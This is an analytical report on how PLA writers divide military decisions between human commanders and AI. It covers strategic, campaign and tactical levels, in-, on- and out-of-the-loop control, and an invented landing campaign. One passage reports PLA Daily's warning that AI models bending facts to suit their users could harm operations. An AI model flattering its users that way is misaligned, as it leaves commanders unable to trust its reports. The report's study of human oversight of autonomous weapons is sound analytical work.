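# Human-led, machine-assisted decision-making in the Chinese military: who decides at each level of command

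## What does "human-led, machine-assisted" mean, and who in the PLA says it?

"Human-led, machine-assisted" (人主机辅) is a Chinese military formula for dividing decision-making between people and artificial intelligence. In the simplest case, a program drafts three plans for an attack, and a commander compares them, chooses one and is responsible for the result, even if the program took only seconds to work through more reports than a whole staff could read. Writers in China's armed forces repeatedly take this position. It is much less clear how far the formula applies, for instance whether a machine is still only assisting when it picks the targets within a plan that a human approved.

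### The terms of the debate

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. The Central Military Commission, a Party and state body chaired by Xi Jinping, commands it. PLA theorists divide war into three levels. Strategic decisions concern the war as a whole, such as when to start or stop it. Campaign decisions concern a linked set of battles in one theatre, roughly what Western armies call the operational level. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as which incoming missile to shoot down first. Many PLA writers would give machines a larger role the lower the level of the decision.

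The same writers expect "informatized warfare", which relies on networks and precision weapons, to give way to "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), a new form of war brought about by AI. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a survey of the debate by Iida of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, reports that Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University defined it in 2018 as warfare that rests mainly on AI technologies and methods. The Chinese government adopted the term in its 2019 defence white paper. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) draws on articles by Chinese writers to describe the PLA's idea of a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

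PLA writers measure the speed of command using an American idea, the decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). An article in PLA Daily (2021), the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, put one cycle at about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003.

A last set of terms describes how much control a person has over a single machine action. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until somebody approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while somebody watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual action. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) reports from a search of the PLA Daily archive that the newspaper's authors use all three terms. They describe commanders who delegate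 limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene.

A commander can therefore lead an operation without being in the loop. Suppose a commander orders a drone swarm to attack any vehicle inside a marked area for the next twenty minutes. The commander leads the operation by setting the task, the area and the time, but no human approves the individual strikes. "Human-led" fits this case about as well as it fits the commander with three plans on the desk, which is one reason to read the Chinese wording carefully.

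### From AlphaGo to a standing position

The debate can be traced fairly clearly to 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat leading human players at the board game Go, and PLA theorists began to argue about what this meant for command. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) lists some of the early results. In July 2016 Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya published an article in *China Military Science* on the challenges that intelligentization would bring to command. The following month the Joint Staff Department, which is the Central Military Commission's organ for operational planning, called in the Party journal *Qiushi* for a joint command system that would use AI, big data and cloud computing in decision-making. In July 2017 the State Council's national AI plan included support for command decisions among AI's military uses.

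The motive was partly ambition. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, describes a PLA that sees the change in warfare as its chance to overtake the American military. Chinese military leaders, including Xi, had also complained since 2015 of the "five incapables" (五个不会), meaning that some commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that drafts plans has an evident appeal for an army with these doubts about its officers. The same doubts make the insistence on the commander's judgment a little awkward.

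In October 2017 the Party Congress endorsed faster military intelligentization. By the end of November a Party news site was carrying an article by Zhang Fengpo whose title translates as "Military intelligence must bring out the role of humans". *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (謝, 2020), a study of PLA thinking in Taiwan's air force journal, cites both. The insistence on a human role is therefore nearly as old as the policy, and not a late correction by officers disappointed with the technology.

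### The formulas

人主机辅 literally means "human main, machine auxiliary". Its first use has no secure date, but the idea appears in articles from 2018 and 2019. Lim cites a 2018 article that calls the human the "leading factor" in war. In April 2019, Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces wrote, in Iida's paraphrase, that humans remain the arbiters, designers and commanders of war, at the core of the decision cycle. That July, an article in PLA Daily (2019) offered a theory to support this view, arguing that intelligent weapons do not show that the human role has shrunk, because people have moved some of their own functions into the weapons.

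That argument is too broad, because if every function inside a weapon counts as a human function in another place, no degree of autonomy could reduce the human role, and "human-led" would be true of any machine that humans had built. A commander needs to know which decisions require a person, whether leading means approving each action or setting limits beforehand, and which person has to do it, but the four characters don't specify any of this.

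人机协同决策 means "human-machine collaborative decision-making". Iida finds the idea in an article by Dong Jianmin in *China National Defense Daily* of 13 February 2019. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田 2020), the Japanese original of Iida's survey, gives the term in Japanese characters. Dong expected collaboration to become the main method of command because human senses and brains cannot take in a battle that changes from moment to moment. He wanted a system that would automatically prompt commanders to make decisions based on the latest analysis.

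A month earlier Li Minghai, also of the National Defense University, had described three kinds of decision-making in PLA Daily. In one, humans take the high-level decisions that call for some artistry, and machines do the computation. In another, a "cloud brain" at the centre of command and control links dispersed units. In the third, which depends on large advances in neural networks, AI makes strategic decisions with no human involvement. At least one prominent author, then, saw human-machine collaboration as compatible with AI eventually making some decisions alone.

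Civilian researchers have not settled how to divide decision power between humans and machines either. *迈向人机共生时代* (朱, 刘 and colleagues, 2025), a review of the psychology of human-machine decisions, lists this among the field's unsolved problems and describes dangers in giving the machine too much power or too little. When Iida surveyed PLA authors, they had not agreed on a name for these shared decisions. Some wrote of "joint" decisions (共同) and others of "mixed" ones (混合), and Iida took this as a sign that they had reached no consensus on the substance.

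"Assist" and "collaborate" are different claims, and some PLA authors distinguish between them. Xu Chunlei and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that the command systems of informatized war are external tools of the human brain, but that future ones will extend it, joining human and machine in a single "command brain". Zhao Xiangang and You Bitao, writing about unmanned forces in 2019, expected the relationship between human and machine to change from master and servant to partners.

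The difference between an assistant and a partner matters when the commander and the machine disagree. An assistant has no say in the decision, so a commander who rejects all three of its plans loses only some time. A partner supplies part of the decision that the commander cannot supply, or cannot check in the minutes available. If the system has merged the radar tracks, ranked the threats and matched weapons to them, a commander who rejects its answer may have no other picture of the battle to decide from. The commander still has the formal right to refuse, but that right is less useful. None of the writers in Iida's survey gives a rule for what should happen in that case.

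"Human-machine fusion" (人机融合) implies a closer union of human and machine and is even vaguer about who has authority. Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, predicted that a composite of human and machine (人机混合) would be the highest form of future intelligence. Kania dates the remark to 2016, though the two broadcasts she cites are from March and October 2017. In March 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College wrote in PLA Daily that warfare was heading towards the ultimate fusion of human and machine intelligence.

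*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, a 2025 review in a Chinese technical journal that includes military command among its applications, divides fusion into decisions that the human dominates, decisions that the machine dominates and decisions that the two make together. Engineers thus use "fusion" for the whole field and "human-led" for one type within it, so an officer who calls for more human-machine fusion has not yet said who decides.

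"Humans plan and AI executes" is the most recent of the formulas. It comes from an article that PLA Daily ran on New Year's Eve 2024. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), a South China Morning Post story reprinted in The Star, gives the phrase only in English. It assigns the machine a different role from "human-led, machine-assisted", though people often read it as a restatement. A machine that assists works on data and options before the decision, while one that executes works after it. Carrying out a plan in combat involves many further choices, about route, timing, target and when to break off, and a machine that executes might make all of them. The PLA Daily article reserves final decisions for commanders, but the newspaper's account doesn't specify whether choosing a target in the middle of an attack counts as one.

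All four phrases could therefore describe quite different armies. Looking at the wider discussion, Kania finds the PLA's approach relatively pragmatic compared with American and NATO debates of the period. Its experts look for arrangements that bring an operational advantage, and they do not treat the traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement. If she is right, "human-led" is partly a judgment about what machines can currently do, and the PLA could revise it. But other PLA authors present human control of the highest decisions as permanent, and the wording alone is not enough to tell which view would prevail.

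### Is it a rule?

Neither Iida nor Lim points to a regulation that contains 人主机辅, and no binding PLA text that uses it appears to be public. Such a rule would most naturally appear in the *Chinese People's Liberation Army Joint Operations Outline (Trial)*, which had been in force for about a year when PLA Daily reviewed it in January 2022. The PLA has not released the Outline's text, which may assign decisions between commanders and machines in detail or may not mention the matter. The articles available to outsiders show what officers are allowed to argue in print, but not what a missile brigade's operators must do.

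Those articles differ considerably in authority. Unpublished orders rank highest, followed by official Party and state texts: the leader's reports to Party congresses, the defence white papers and the national AI plan. These texts commit the leadership, but only in very general language. They direct the PLA to use AI without specifying how decisions should be divided between humans and machines. Statements issued in the name of a whole department, such as the Joint Staff Department's article in *Qiushi*, rank just below them because they come from bodies with real responsibility for command.

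Official textbooks are the best source after doctrine itself. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute. It sets out how the PLA wants officers to think about war, but it is updated slowly. The 2013 edition that Iida cites explains informatized warfare and predates the argument over AlphaGo. Most of the detail on the years since then comes from newspapers.

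An unsigned "commentator" piece in PLA Daily carries the newspaper's own authority. Officers and academics sign the articles on its theory pages, where most of the argument over AI and command takes place. These pages leave room for dispute; the one of 7 May 2020, for example, has a column headed 观点争鸣, roughly "contending views". An article there is an opinion that editors have cleared. It is weak evidence of policy on its own, and stronger evidence when many others agree with it over several years.

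Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final say over AI, or the responsibility, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. This is the best evidence that the position belongs to the institution and is more than a favourite theme of a few professors. The increase is less significant, because articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled over the same years. Lim counted by keywords, including "human-in-the-loop", so an article could qualify on its phrasing without making much of an argument. Because PLA Daily publishes nothing without authorization, Lim treats the count as evidence of institutional commitment and cautions that it shows little about what officers privately believe.

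The services also have their own newspapers, which serve a more practical purpose. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024) is an American translation of an article from a series in *People's Navy*. The newspaper ran the series after Xi's 2022 Party Congress report to teach naval personnel about intelligent warfare. (The author who wrote about masters and partners in 2019 was also named Zhao Xiangang.) The series is good evidence of what the navy wants its people to learn, but weaker evidence that anyone has decided who may authorize a launch.

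Technical journals publish work by researchers at military universities, laboratories and defence companies on systems that somebody might build. These articles are often more candid than the newspapers about machine-dominated decisions, but they describe proposals rather than orders. Individual officers who write for foreign readers carry the least institutional weight. When Colonel Liu Xiaoguang tells an English-speaking audience that the trend toward military intelligence is hard to resist, he is giving an informed officer's opinion, which commits nobody else.

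In January 2025 PLA Daily gave a full page to an essay on artificial general intelligence by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Hu is a leading wargaming expert at the National Defense University, and his standing may give the essay more weight than its venue would. Western policy outlets largely ignored it. After a partial translation elsewhere introduced errors, a translator used AI to help produce a full English version, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), and then edited it. Much of the foreign discussion of these formulas relies on such translations, which can easily blur the difference between "assist" and "collaborate".

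### Criticism at one remove

PLA authors sometimes raise a concern by reporting someone else's argument. *自主武器如何变革未来战争* (朱 and 龙, 2019), by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, reviews *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu and Long write that the book's central question is whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. They summarise the risks Scharre sees to strategic stability, the laws of war and ethics, and add that his position has limitations and that the book is a useful reference. The review gives Chinese readers the case against delegating these decisions without criticising any Chinese programme.

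An article in PLA Daily (2020) is similarly indirect about China. Its author warns that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, and imagines a fully automated battlefield where AI picks out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war begins. The author writes that "some countries" (一些国家) might slide into an AI arms race and that no great power dares to fall behind. China would seem to be one of those powers, but the author does not say so.

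The indirect criticism in these texts is inferred from how they look, and no PLA author could easily confirm it. A review of an American book may be only a review, and "some countries" is a stock phrase in Chinese official prose. It is safest to treat the texts as evidence that a concern is circulating among Chinese officers and scholars, rather than as coded dissent.

PLA writers do not always need the detour. In 2026 PLA Daily warned plainly that AI models which bend the facts to suit their users could harm the PLA's own operations, as Liu reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. PLA writers discuss faults in the technology openly, but they are less open about faults in the political system that will use it. Lim found many articles on bad data and many on false reporting, but none that connected the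 purge of senior officers to the quality of the data that military AI would learn from.

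## Which decisions go to humans and which to machines at each level of command?

The most explicit public answer is an April 2019 article in PLA Daily, in which Yuan Yun and two co-authors from the Academy of Military Science proposed how much authority AI should have at each of the three levels of war. Its title begins with 也谈 ("also on"), which usually means that a Chinese writer is joining an existing debate, in this case about "autonomous decision-making" by command systems. Unlike the formulas, the article names particular decisions. Iida condenses it into a single paragraph, so some of the gaps in the scheme may come from the summary.

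### Yuan Yun's scheme

The strategic, campaign and tactical levels correspond roughly to different headquarters. Kania describes a reform that gave the Central Military Commission a joint operations command centre and, as of January 2016, set up theatre commands with their own centres. Strategic decisions would fall to the commission and the Party leadership, campaign decisions to a theatre commander, and tactical decisions to brigades, ships and missile batteries.

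At the strategic level, Yuan and colleagues would have humans decide on personnel, when combat starts and ends, and the control of weapons that can cause large-scale casualties, with AI in an auxiliary role. They add that humans will still need the final say even if the technology improves rapidly, which makes this the firmest part of the scheme.

The division between humans and machines is much looser at the campaign level. Yuan and colleagues think AI could take over part of the authority for planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources, which they expect would save resources and speed up decisions. But Iida's summary doesn't specify which part, and these four activities make up a large share of a campaign headquarters' work. The description would fit both a program that drafts a plan for the commander to sign and one that reassigns a brigade without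 human approval.

An older campaign illustrates why that vagueness matters. According to an essay in PLA Daily, Communist commanders under Nie Rongzhen had just destroyed the enemy forces around Shijiazhuang in April 1947 and meant to push west along the railway when seven enemy regiments attacked Shengfang, a town in Communist-held central Hebei. The commanders carried on rather than turn back to help, and Mao telegraphed his approval. A planning program could have compared marching distances and counted regiments for them. But deciding whether to let the enemy's attack determine their next move is also "planning", and it's not obvious that Yuan and colleagues would want a machine to share in that decision.

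Other authors more clearly leave command of the campaign to humans. Li Fenglei works at an institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state arms maker with an interest in the wide use of uncrewed weapons. Li and colleagues wrote in 2018 that people would withdraw from the front to the rear, where they would decide strategy and command the campaign, while machines went forward to carry out the tactical side of the war. Iida uses this description to summarize where PLA writers think combat is heading. Li calls it "machine-led warfare", which sounds like the opposite of "human-led, machine-assisted", but the two terms are compatible if they describe different levels of command.

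At the tactical level, Yuan and colleagues give AI the central role, including in selecting targets and authorising attacks, because of its speed. A writer in PLA Daily later called decisions based only on a commander's experience dull and slow. Yuan and colleagues single out air defence, missile defence and network defence as tasks where the command system itself should have command authority. These are the easiest cases for delegation because all three are defensive and involve stopping something that moves very fast. But the scheme is not limited to them. That December, Zhou Xiaocheng and Gao Dongming, who shares a name with one of Yuan's co-authors, wrote in PLA Daily about uncrewed systems that would search for targets, tell friend from foe and attack, all based on the systems' own analysis.

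Yuan and colleagues say humans should still take direct command of a tactical action when it is politically sensitive, has a special objective, or takes place in a complex environment. The first two exceptions are fairly natural, but the third could leave the rule with no effect. Few battles take place in a simple environment, so an officer who wanted to keep every decision could always cite this exception.

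In practice, all three exceptions also depend on somebody noticing that the case is exceptional. If the machine has authority because people are too slow, people will usually be too slow to notice as well. The exceptions can only work if an officer decides hours or months earlier which areas, target types or times require the machine to stop for a human decision, and writes that list into the system.

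Practice may have lagged behind the claim by Yuan and colleagues (2019) that the transfer of tactical authority to AI was accelerating. An author in PLA Daily (2023) still described uncrewed platforms that fight in formation with crewed ones as weak performers with little autonomy. A ground robot must first be able to keep pace with crewed vehicles over the same terrain. The author proposed a limited role for the uncrewed platforms, well short of permission to attack. People would set the starting state, the end state and the constraints in between, and the platform would hold formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from the crewed vehicles with some independence.

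The table compares these proposals. One entry, from a 2021 PLA Daily article on precision strikes, is a prediction that machine sensing will combine with human judgment and experience to identify the enemy's key targets.

| Level | Humans decide | The machine prepares | The machine may decide alone | Who proposes this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Personnel; when combat starts and ends; control of mass-casualty weapons | Unspecified support for the leaders' decisions | Nothing | Yuan and colleagues, in Iida's summary |
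| Campaign | Overall command of the campaign; the choice of key targets | Plans, task assignments, resource allocations; analysis of sensor data on possible targets | An unspecified part of planning, tasking, targeting and allocation | Yuan and colleagues and Li Fenglei, both in Iida; PLA Daily on key targets |
| Tactical | Politically sensitive actions, special objectives, complex environments; the limits within which a platform moves | Target data and recommended actions | Target selection and permission to attack, above all in air, missile and network defence; formation-keeping and evasion | Yuan and colleagues, in Iida; PLA Daily on formation and evasion |

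Target selection appears at two levels because it covers different kinds of decisions. Choosing which of an enemy's headquarters to destroy in the first week is a campaign decision, while choosing which of six incoming missiles to shoot at first is a tactical one. But many targeting decisions fall between these. For example, a command vehicle that a drone finds on a road is a tactical target, but it may also be on the campaign list. A commander with only this scheme to go by would not know whether the drone may fire.

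### How many writers agree?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan analysed 52 articles by Chinese writers for CNA, an American research organisation. The articles came from six outlets and were dated October 2017 to December 2020. Most of these writers would keep humans in command at the strategic level but give them only limited control of machines at tactical levels.

This is useful because it comes from a defined sample, whereas Iida chooses authors to illustrate positions. The sample is small, though, and the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they cover nearly the same years of the same published debate. Both sets of articles also predate ChatGPT, and a writer in 2019 had better reason to think machines were bad at planning than a writer does today.

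"Limited control" could also mean either watching the machine as it operates or only setting its boundaries beforehand. We can infer little about which meaning the writers intend from their agreement about levels of command.

### The textbook of 2020

A textbook would normally carry more weight than any of these articles. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* comes from the National Defense University, so it is not simply an update of the Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) finds that the 2020 edition treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. Mayer also finds that it acknowledges that operations need flexibility, but presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not as a reason to give subordinates more autonomy.

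This reading deserves some caution, because Mayer is a doctoral student in business administration and supports it by citing the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, not a passage from the textbook. If he is right, the textbook focuses more on which human decides, a question that Yuan and colleagues leave out of their level-by-level scheme for dividing decisions between humans and machines.

The two questions interact. Suppose AI lets a theatre headquarters follow every company in real time and work out orders for each of them. The headquarters could then take over decisions that used to belong to a battalion commander. Humans would still make those decisions, so "human-led" would still be true, but the battalion commander would have lost most of his authority and might feel much as if he were taking orders from a machine.

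*How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, suggests that China and the United States may end up with similar technology. The American advantage could then come from mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how.

Kania's account of the PLA is less one-sided than Mayer's. She finds that the PLA takes a unified, centralised approach at the strategic level and for joint operations, but also recognises that commanders in a confusing battle need to use their own initiative. She cites a November 2024 PLA Daily article on giving front-line commanders more scope to do so. She thinks the theatre commands may be training to mix the two approaches depending on the echelon and the mission. That seems more plausible than total centralisation, which would fail if the enemy cut the link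 to headquarters.

### Writers who draw the line elsewhere

Some authors would keep humans central at every level. One article in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample keeps them throughout the decision loop. Wang Ronghui places people at the core of the decision cycle and, in Iida's summary, makes no exception for tactics. In September 2019, *People's Daily* ran a piece by Chu Li titled, in translation, "Intelligentized warfare will not send people away".

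It is unclear how much Wang disagrees with Yuan. Wang counts designing among the human roles in war, and a designer's work can be finished before the war begins. If that is enough to put people at the core of the cycle, Wang and Yuan could run the same missile battery in the same way. They would disagree only if Wang wanted a person to approve each shot, which Iida's summary doesn't cover.

The writers don't form fixed camps either. Xu Chunlei and Yang Wenzhe co-wrote the "command brain" article of 21 January 2020. A week earlier, they had co-written an article on what would *not* change in intelligentized war, and Iida lists it among the texts that stress the human role. They may have seen no tension between the two, or a pair of articles on what changes and what doesn't may simply have suited a theory page.

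Writers disagree more sharply about whether machines should take on decisions at higher levels of command. Iida reports that some want AI to work at these levels as it improves, though he judges the view that humans should have the final say there to be firmly entrenched. Li Minghai forecast that AI would make strategic decisions alone. Three months later, in the same newspaper, Yuan and colleagues insisted that no improvement in the technology would justify this. Li, however, was describing what neural networks might become able to do, which is not quite the same as proposing to use them that way.

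Engineers are working on campaign-level command systems with little discussion of authority. Kania lists several Chinese papers from the end of 2024 on command systems built from large language models. One, with authors from the National University of Defense Technology, the Army Engineering University and the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, proposes several language-model agents that work through the command process in nested loops. Kania expects such models to be useful for generating courses of action, the staff work that precedes a campaign decision. This work doesn't give machines the authority to decide, but it extends their role in preparing decisions to a level where little software could have done so in 2019.

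Li Minghai also takes a third approach, dividing decisions by the kind of thinking they need. In his human-machine type of decision-making, people contribute creativity, flexibility and initiative, and machines contribute speed, precision and freedom from fatigue. The article on precision strikes divides the work similarly. It describes a sequence of finding a target, tracking it, striking it and assessing the result, with command and control running through all four steps. In this sequence, people use their experience to recognise what matters most to the enemy.

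Dividing decisions by function often gives the same answer as dividing them by level, since high-level decisions tend to need more judgment and low-level ones more calculation. The two methods differ when a high-level decision needs calculation, such as working out how many ships a landing needs, which a functional division would give to machines. They also differ when a low-level decision needs judgment. Computing where an interceptor will meet a missile is calculation, but deciding whether an odd radar track is an attacker or an airliner in trouble takes judgment, even though both happen at the same console within the same minute. Yuan's exception for politically sensitive cases looks like an attempt to handle these low-level judgments by adding a functional rule to a scheme that otherwise goes by level.

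Dong Jianmin's view of future command casts doubt on both approaches. He argued in February 2019 that the vertical structure of command, from the high command down to units in the field, would no longer be viable in intelligentized war. If he is right, it is unclear what "campaign level" would refer to, because the levels in Yuan's scheme are levels of that structure. Dong's argument also conflicts with the centralising tendency that Mayer finds in the textbook. An army could use the same network to flatten its hierarchy or to tighten it, and Chinese writers have argued for something like each.

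### Has the scheme changed since 2024?

The principle at the top has not changed. "Humans plan and AI executes", the formula from the end of 2024, still leaves final decisions to commanders, and Lim's search, which runs to June 2026, is consistent with this. The push for more capable systems has also continued. In July 2026 a writer in PLA Daily called for a leap in intelligentized command and control, arguing that battlefields had become more complex and more fiercely contested.

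Recent sources seem to differ on who should plan at the campaign level. Taken literally, "humans plan" would return to people the planning authority that Yuan and colleagues were willing to share with machines in 2019, whereas the work on language-model agents gives machines more of the planning. The two positions are compatible if "planning" means approving a plan in the first case and writing one in the second, which may well be how PLA officers understand it. Machines would then do most of the work, and the commander would approve the result. Because "planning" can mean either job, claims that the PLA has become stricter or laxer since 2019 call for caution.

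### A constructed example: a landing campaign

The following landing is invented, including all its numbers. It takes one operation from the top of the scheme to the bottom.

**The decision to fight.** China's leaders consider whether to land an army on a defended island. A program has estimated how quickly the defender can call up reserves, and it forecasts nine days of calm sea in the coming month. The leaders decide to fight, set the date and the conditions for stopping, and forbid any attack on neutral states' ships or aircraft. Under Yuan's scheme, humans make all of these decisions and the machine only assists. Its forecast can still influence the leaders, because nine calm days is a reason to hurry and they can't easily check it.

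The theatre commander has to choose between two landing beaches. The program calculates that the northern beach would get four battalions ashore on the first tide, with the defender's reserve arriving after six hours. The southern beach would get only three battalions ashore, but the reserve would take fourteen hours to reach it. The program ranks the northern beach first because the staff asked it to get as many troops ashore as possible on the first tide. The commander prefers the extra eight hours before the reserve arrives and chooses the southern beach.

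This arrangement would fit both Li Fenglei's idea of a human commanding a campaign and Li Minghai's idea that machines calculate while humans exercise judgement. Yuan's scheme permits it but doesn't require it, because under that scheme AI might hold some authority over planning. A program could therefore choose the beach, provided that a human had decided to fight.

**The allotment of fires.** The headquarters now has to divide its missiles among targets. This is the sort of work that software does well, and Kania notes that a Chinese company called Starsee already advertises a system for pairing weapons with targets. Assume that each missile has a 60 per cent chance of destroying what it is aimed at, independently of the others. Two missiles destroy a radar with a probability of

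1 − 0.4² = 0.84

and three with a probability of

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

The third missile therefore adds 0.096. It would add 0.6 if it were aimed at a fuel depot that no other missile will hit.

Where the third missile should go depends on how much the radar is worth compared with the depot. If the staff told the program that the radar is worth five times as much, the missile adds 5 × 0.096 = 0.48 at the radar and 0.6 at the depot, so the program sends it to the depot. If they said ten times, it adds 0.96 at the radar and goes there. The program switches to the radar when the ratio passes 6.25. The program made the allocation in both cases, but the person who entered the ratio in effect made the decision, and that was quite possibly a junior officer who thought of it as a setting. A rule that "AI may allocate resources" needs a second rule about who sets the values, and Iida's summary of Yuan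 doesn't include one.

In a hypothetical landing, a battalion has to move inland, either through a town or around it over soft ground. The program recommends going through the town, which would save forty minutes. Yuan's scheme tends to give tactical decisions like this one to the machine, but two of its exceptions return the decision to a human here, because the town is full of civilians and is a complex environment. The battalion commander chooses the soft ground and sets start and end points for his uncrewed vehicles. Between those points, the vehicles keep formation and avoid fire by themselves, much as the 2023 PLA Daily author wanted.

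But the theatre headquarters can see the same map, and it can order the battalion through the town to save the forty minutes. A human decides in either case, and the scheme has no rule favouring the commander who can see the streets over the headquarters.

A missile is approaching one of the transport ships at 300 metres per second. The ship's radar detects it 25 kilometres away, about 83 seconds before impact. The defence system identifies the missile, chooses an interceptor and fires. No person chooses the target, which is how Yuan and colleagues intended the scheme to work.

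A second radar track is slower and is climbing along a civilian air route. The system holds its fire and alerts an operator because the leaders banned attacks on neutral aircraft weeks ago, and an officer somewhere between them and the system translated "neutral aircraft" into ranges of speeds, heights and routes. That translation determines which aircraft the system fires on, but it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels of command. If the officer set the ranges too narrowly, the system would fire on an airliner even though everyone involved had followed the rules.

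As the attack continues, the system fires 40 of the fleet's 60 interceptors in ten minutes, and each shot is correct on its own. The theatre commander now has too few left to protect the second wave and has to postpone it by two days. Whether to postpone it is a campaign decision, but the machine's 40 tactical decisions have left the commander no choice. A cap on how many interceptors the system may fire before asking permission would give the choice back to the commander, but it would also cause a pause in the middle of an attack.

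## Is the human in the loop, on the loop or out of it?

In the hypothetical landing, the ship's defence system fired 40 interceptors without anyone approving any of the shots. Whether a human was still leading depends on what the operator could see and stop, and on who had set the system's limits. Lim writes in War on the Rocks that the progression from in the loop to on the loop to out of the loop is a familiar one in PLA Daily.

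### In the loop as an intermediate stage

On 17 March 2022 the newspaper ran an article by Yan Ke, Yang Kuo and Shi Tongbo, which CNA's newsletter *The China AI and Autonomy Report Issue 12* (2022) summarises under the title "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems". Yan and colleagues describe in-the-loop control as an intermediate stage that armies will outgrow, in which people and computers interact a great deal and computers take over some of the work of command. They expect computers to do more of this work, and do it more reliably, as AI improves, so people will come to trust them. Armies will then move to on-the-loop control, in which commanders no longer control the weapons directly but can step in to change an operation's direction, targets or speed.

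If this is right, a Chinese system's need for human approval today is weak evidence that the PLA means to keep requiring it. Yan and colleagues also seem to use "in the loop" more loosely than usual. In CNA's summary, they define the stage by how much people and machines interact, and don't require the machine to wait for human approval.

The article's Chinese title also differs from CNA's English translation, which puts the human "on the loop". The Chinese phrase, 人在环外, literally means "human outside the loop", and Chinese has a separate phrase for "on the loop" (人在环上). CNA probably translated the title to fit the content, since a commander who can redirect an attack is on the loop by the ordinary definition. But someone sorting articles by title would classify this one as a call to remove the human if they used the Chinese, and as a call for supervision if they used the English.

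Other Chinese writers treat the positions more as options to switch between than as successive stages. In PLA Daily (2021), Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili want forces to flexibly adjust the human's position relative to the loop during a precision strike, so that people sometimes "manage" a missile after launch and sometimes don't. (The wording plays on the Chinese term for "fire and forget", which literally means not managing a weapon after launch.) The technical review *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* bases the choice on the task, keeping a human in the loop for uncertain, open-ended tasks and letting the machine lead when there is less uncertainty.

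An army that thinks of in, on and out of the loop as settings can return to human approval when a battle becomes politically dangerous, whereas one that thinks of them as stages would see that move as going backwards.

### A naval researcher on the human role

Twelve days after the article by Yan and colleagues, PLA Daily published one by Xiao Xingfu of the PLA Naval Research Academy on the role of humans in unmanned operations. Xiao thinks that people will stay essential however autonomous the systems become. In CNA's summary, Xiao describes tasks for them at every stage. During development, they write the algorithms that keep the systems within the laws of war. They plan the mission and decide when and how to use the systems. During the mission, they monitor the systems, intervene if necessary and reassign them as the battle changes. Afterwards, they judge the results and adjust the next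 operation.

People would keep some of these jobs longer than others. Xiao says people have to redirect unmanned systems because autonomy is currently limited, and that reason weakens as the technology improves. The need to keep weapons within the laws of war doesn't come from technical limits, so people could keep that job however much the technology improves.

Xiao and Yan disagree less than their titles suggest. In CNA's summaries, both would let people intervene, but neither asks for a person to approve each action. Yan and colleagues expect supervision to loosen as people come to trust the machines, whereas Xiao requires that the system let people monitor it and intervene. Xiao also considers who would supervise. The article's Chinese title refers to 有人建设, roughly "building up the human side", and it proposes incentives for operators to stay in the PLA and a unified training programme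 with extra courses on AI. Training matters because a right to intervene is of little use to operators who don't understand the system.

### What on-the-loop command has to settle

On-the-loop command depends on bounded delegation, or permission given in advance for a machine to decide within set limits of task, time, area or target. The drone swarm, which was limited to a marked area and twenty minutes, was an example. The PLA texts cover some parts of such a delegation order much better than others.

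Hao and colleagues are clearest about what a human must authorise before a strike. They write that people must decide whether, when and how to strike, because the targets of precision strikes are special and strategically important. This reason resembles the argument for dividing decisions by level of command. Once people have made those decisions, in the authors' view, AI can improve command and control of the whole action.

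The limits on the machine are vaguer. In PLA Daily (2023), Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong give the uncrewed platforms in a mixed team the start, end and constraints mentioned earlier. Hao and colleagues mention a mission area for one type of attack. Xiao's limit is the laws of war, which are much harder to program than an area. Software can check whether a drone has left its area, but deciding whether an attack would harm too many civilians for its military value requires judgment. None of these texts sets a time when the machine's permission expires.

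Yan and colleagues want to give the supervisor three-dimensional displays and virtual reality, with voice commands and brain-machine interfaces replacing the keyboard. Hao and colleagues want the system to be able to show its plan visually so that the commander can decide quickly. These proposals would make a display faster to read, but they don't require it to show what a supervisor probably needs most, which is how confident the program is and which other explanations of the radar picture it rejected.

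A supervisor can step in by vetoing a strike, which the machine announces and then carries out unless the supervisor objects, or by taking over to steer the weapon or give it a new target. Yan and colleagues describe something closer to a takeover. Either requires equipment as well as authority. Zhao and Lü distinguish three levels of control over an uncrewed platform: receiving its sensor data directly, controlling its payload, and controlling both its payload and its movements.

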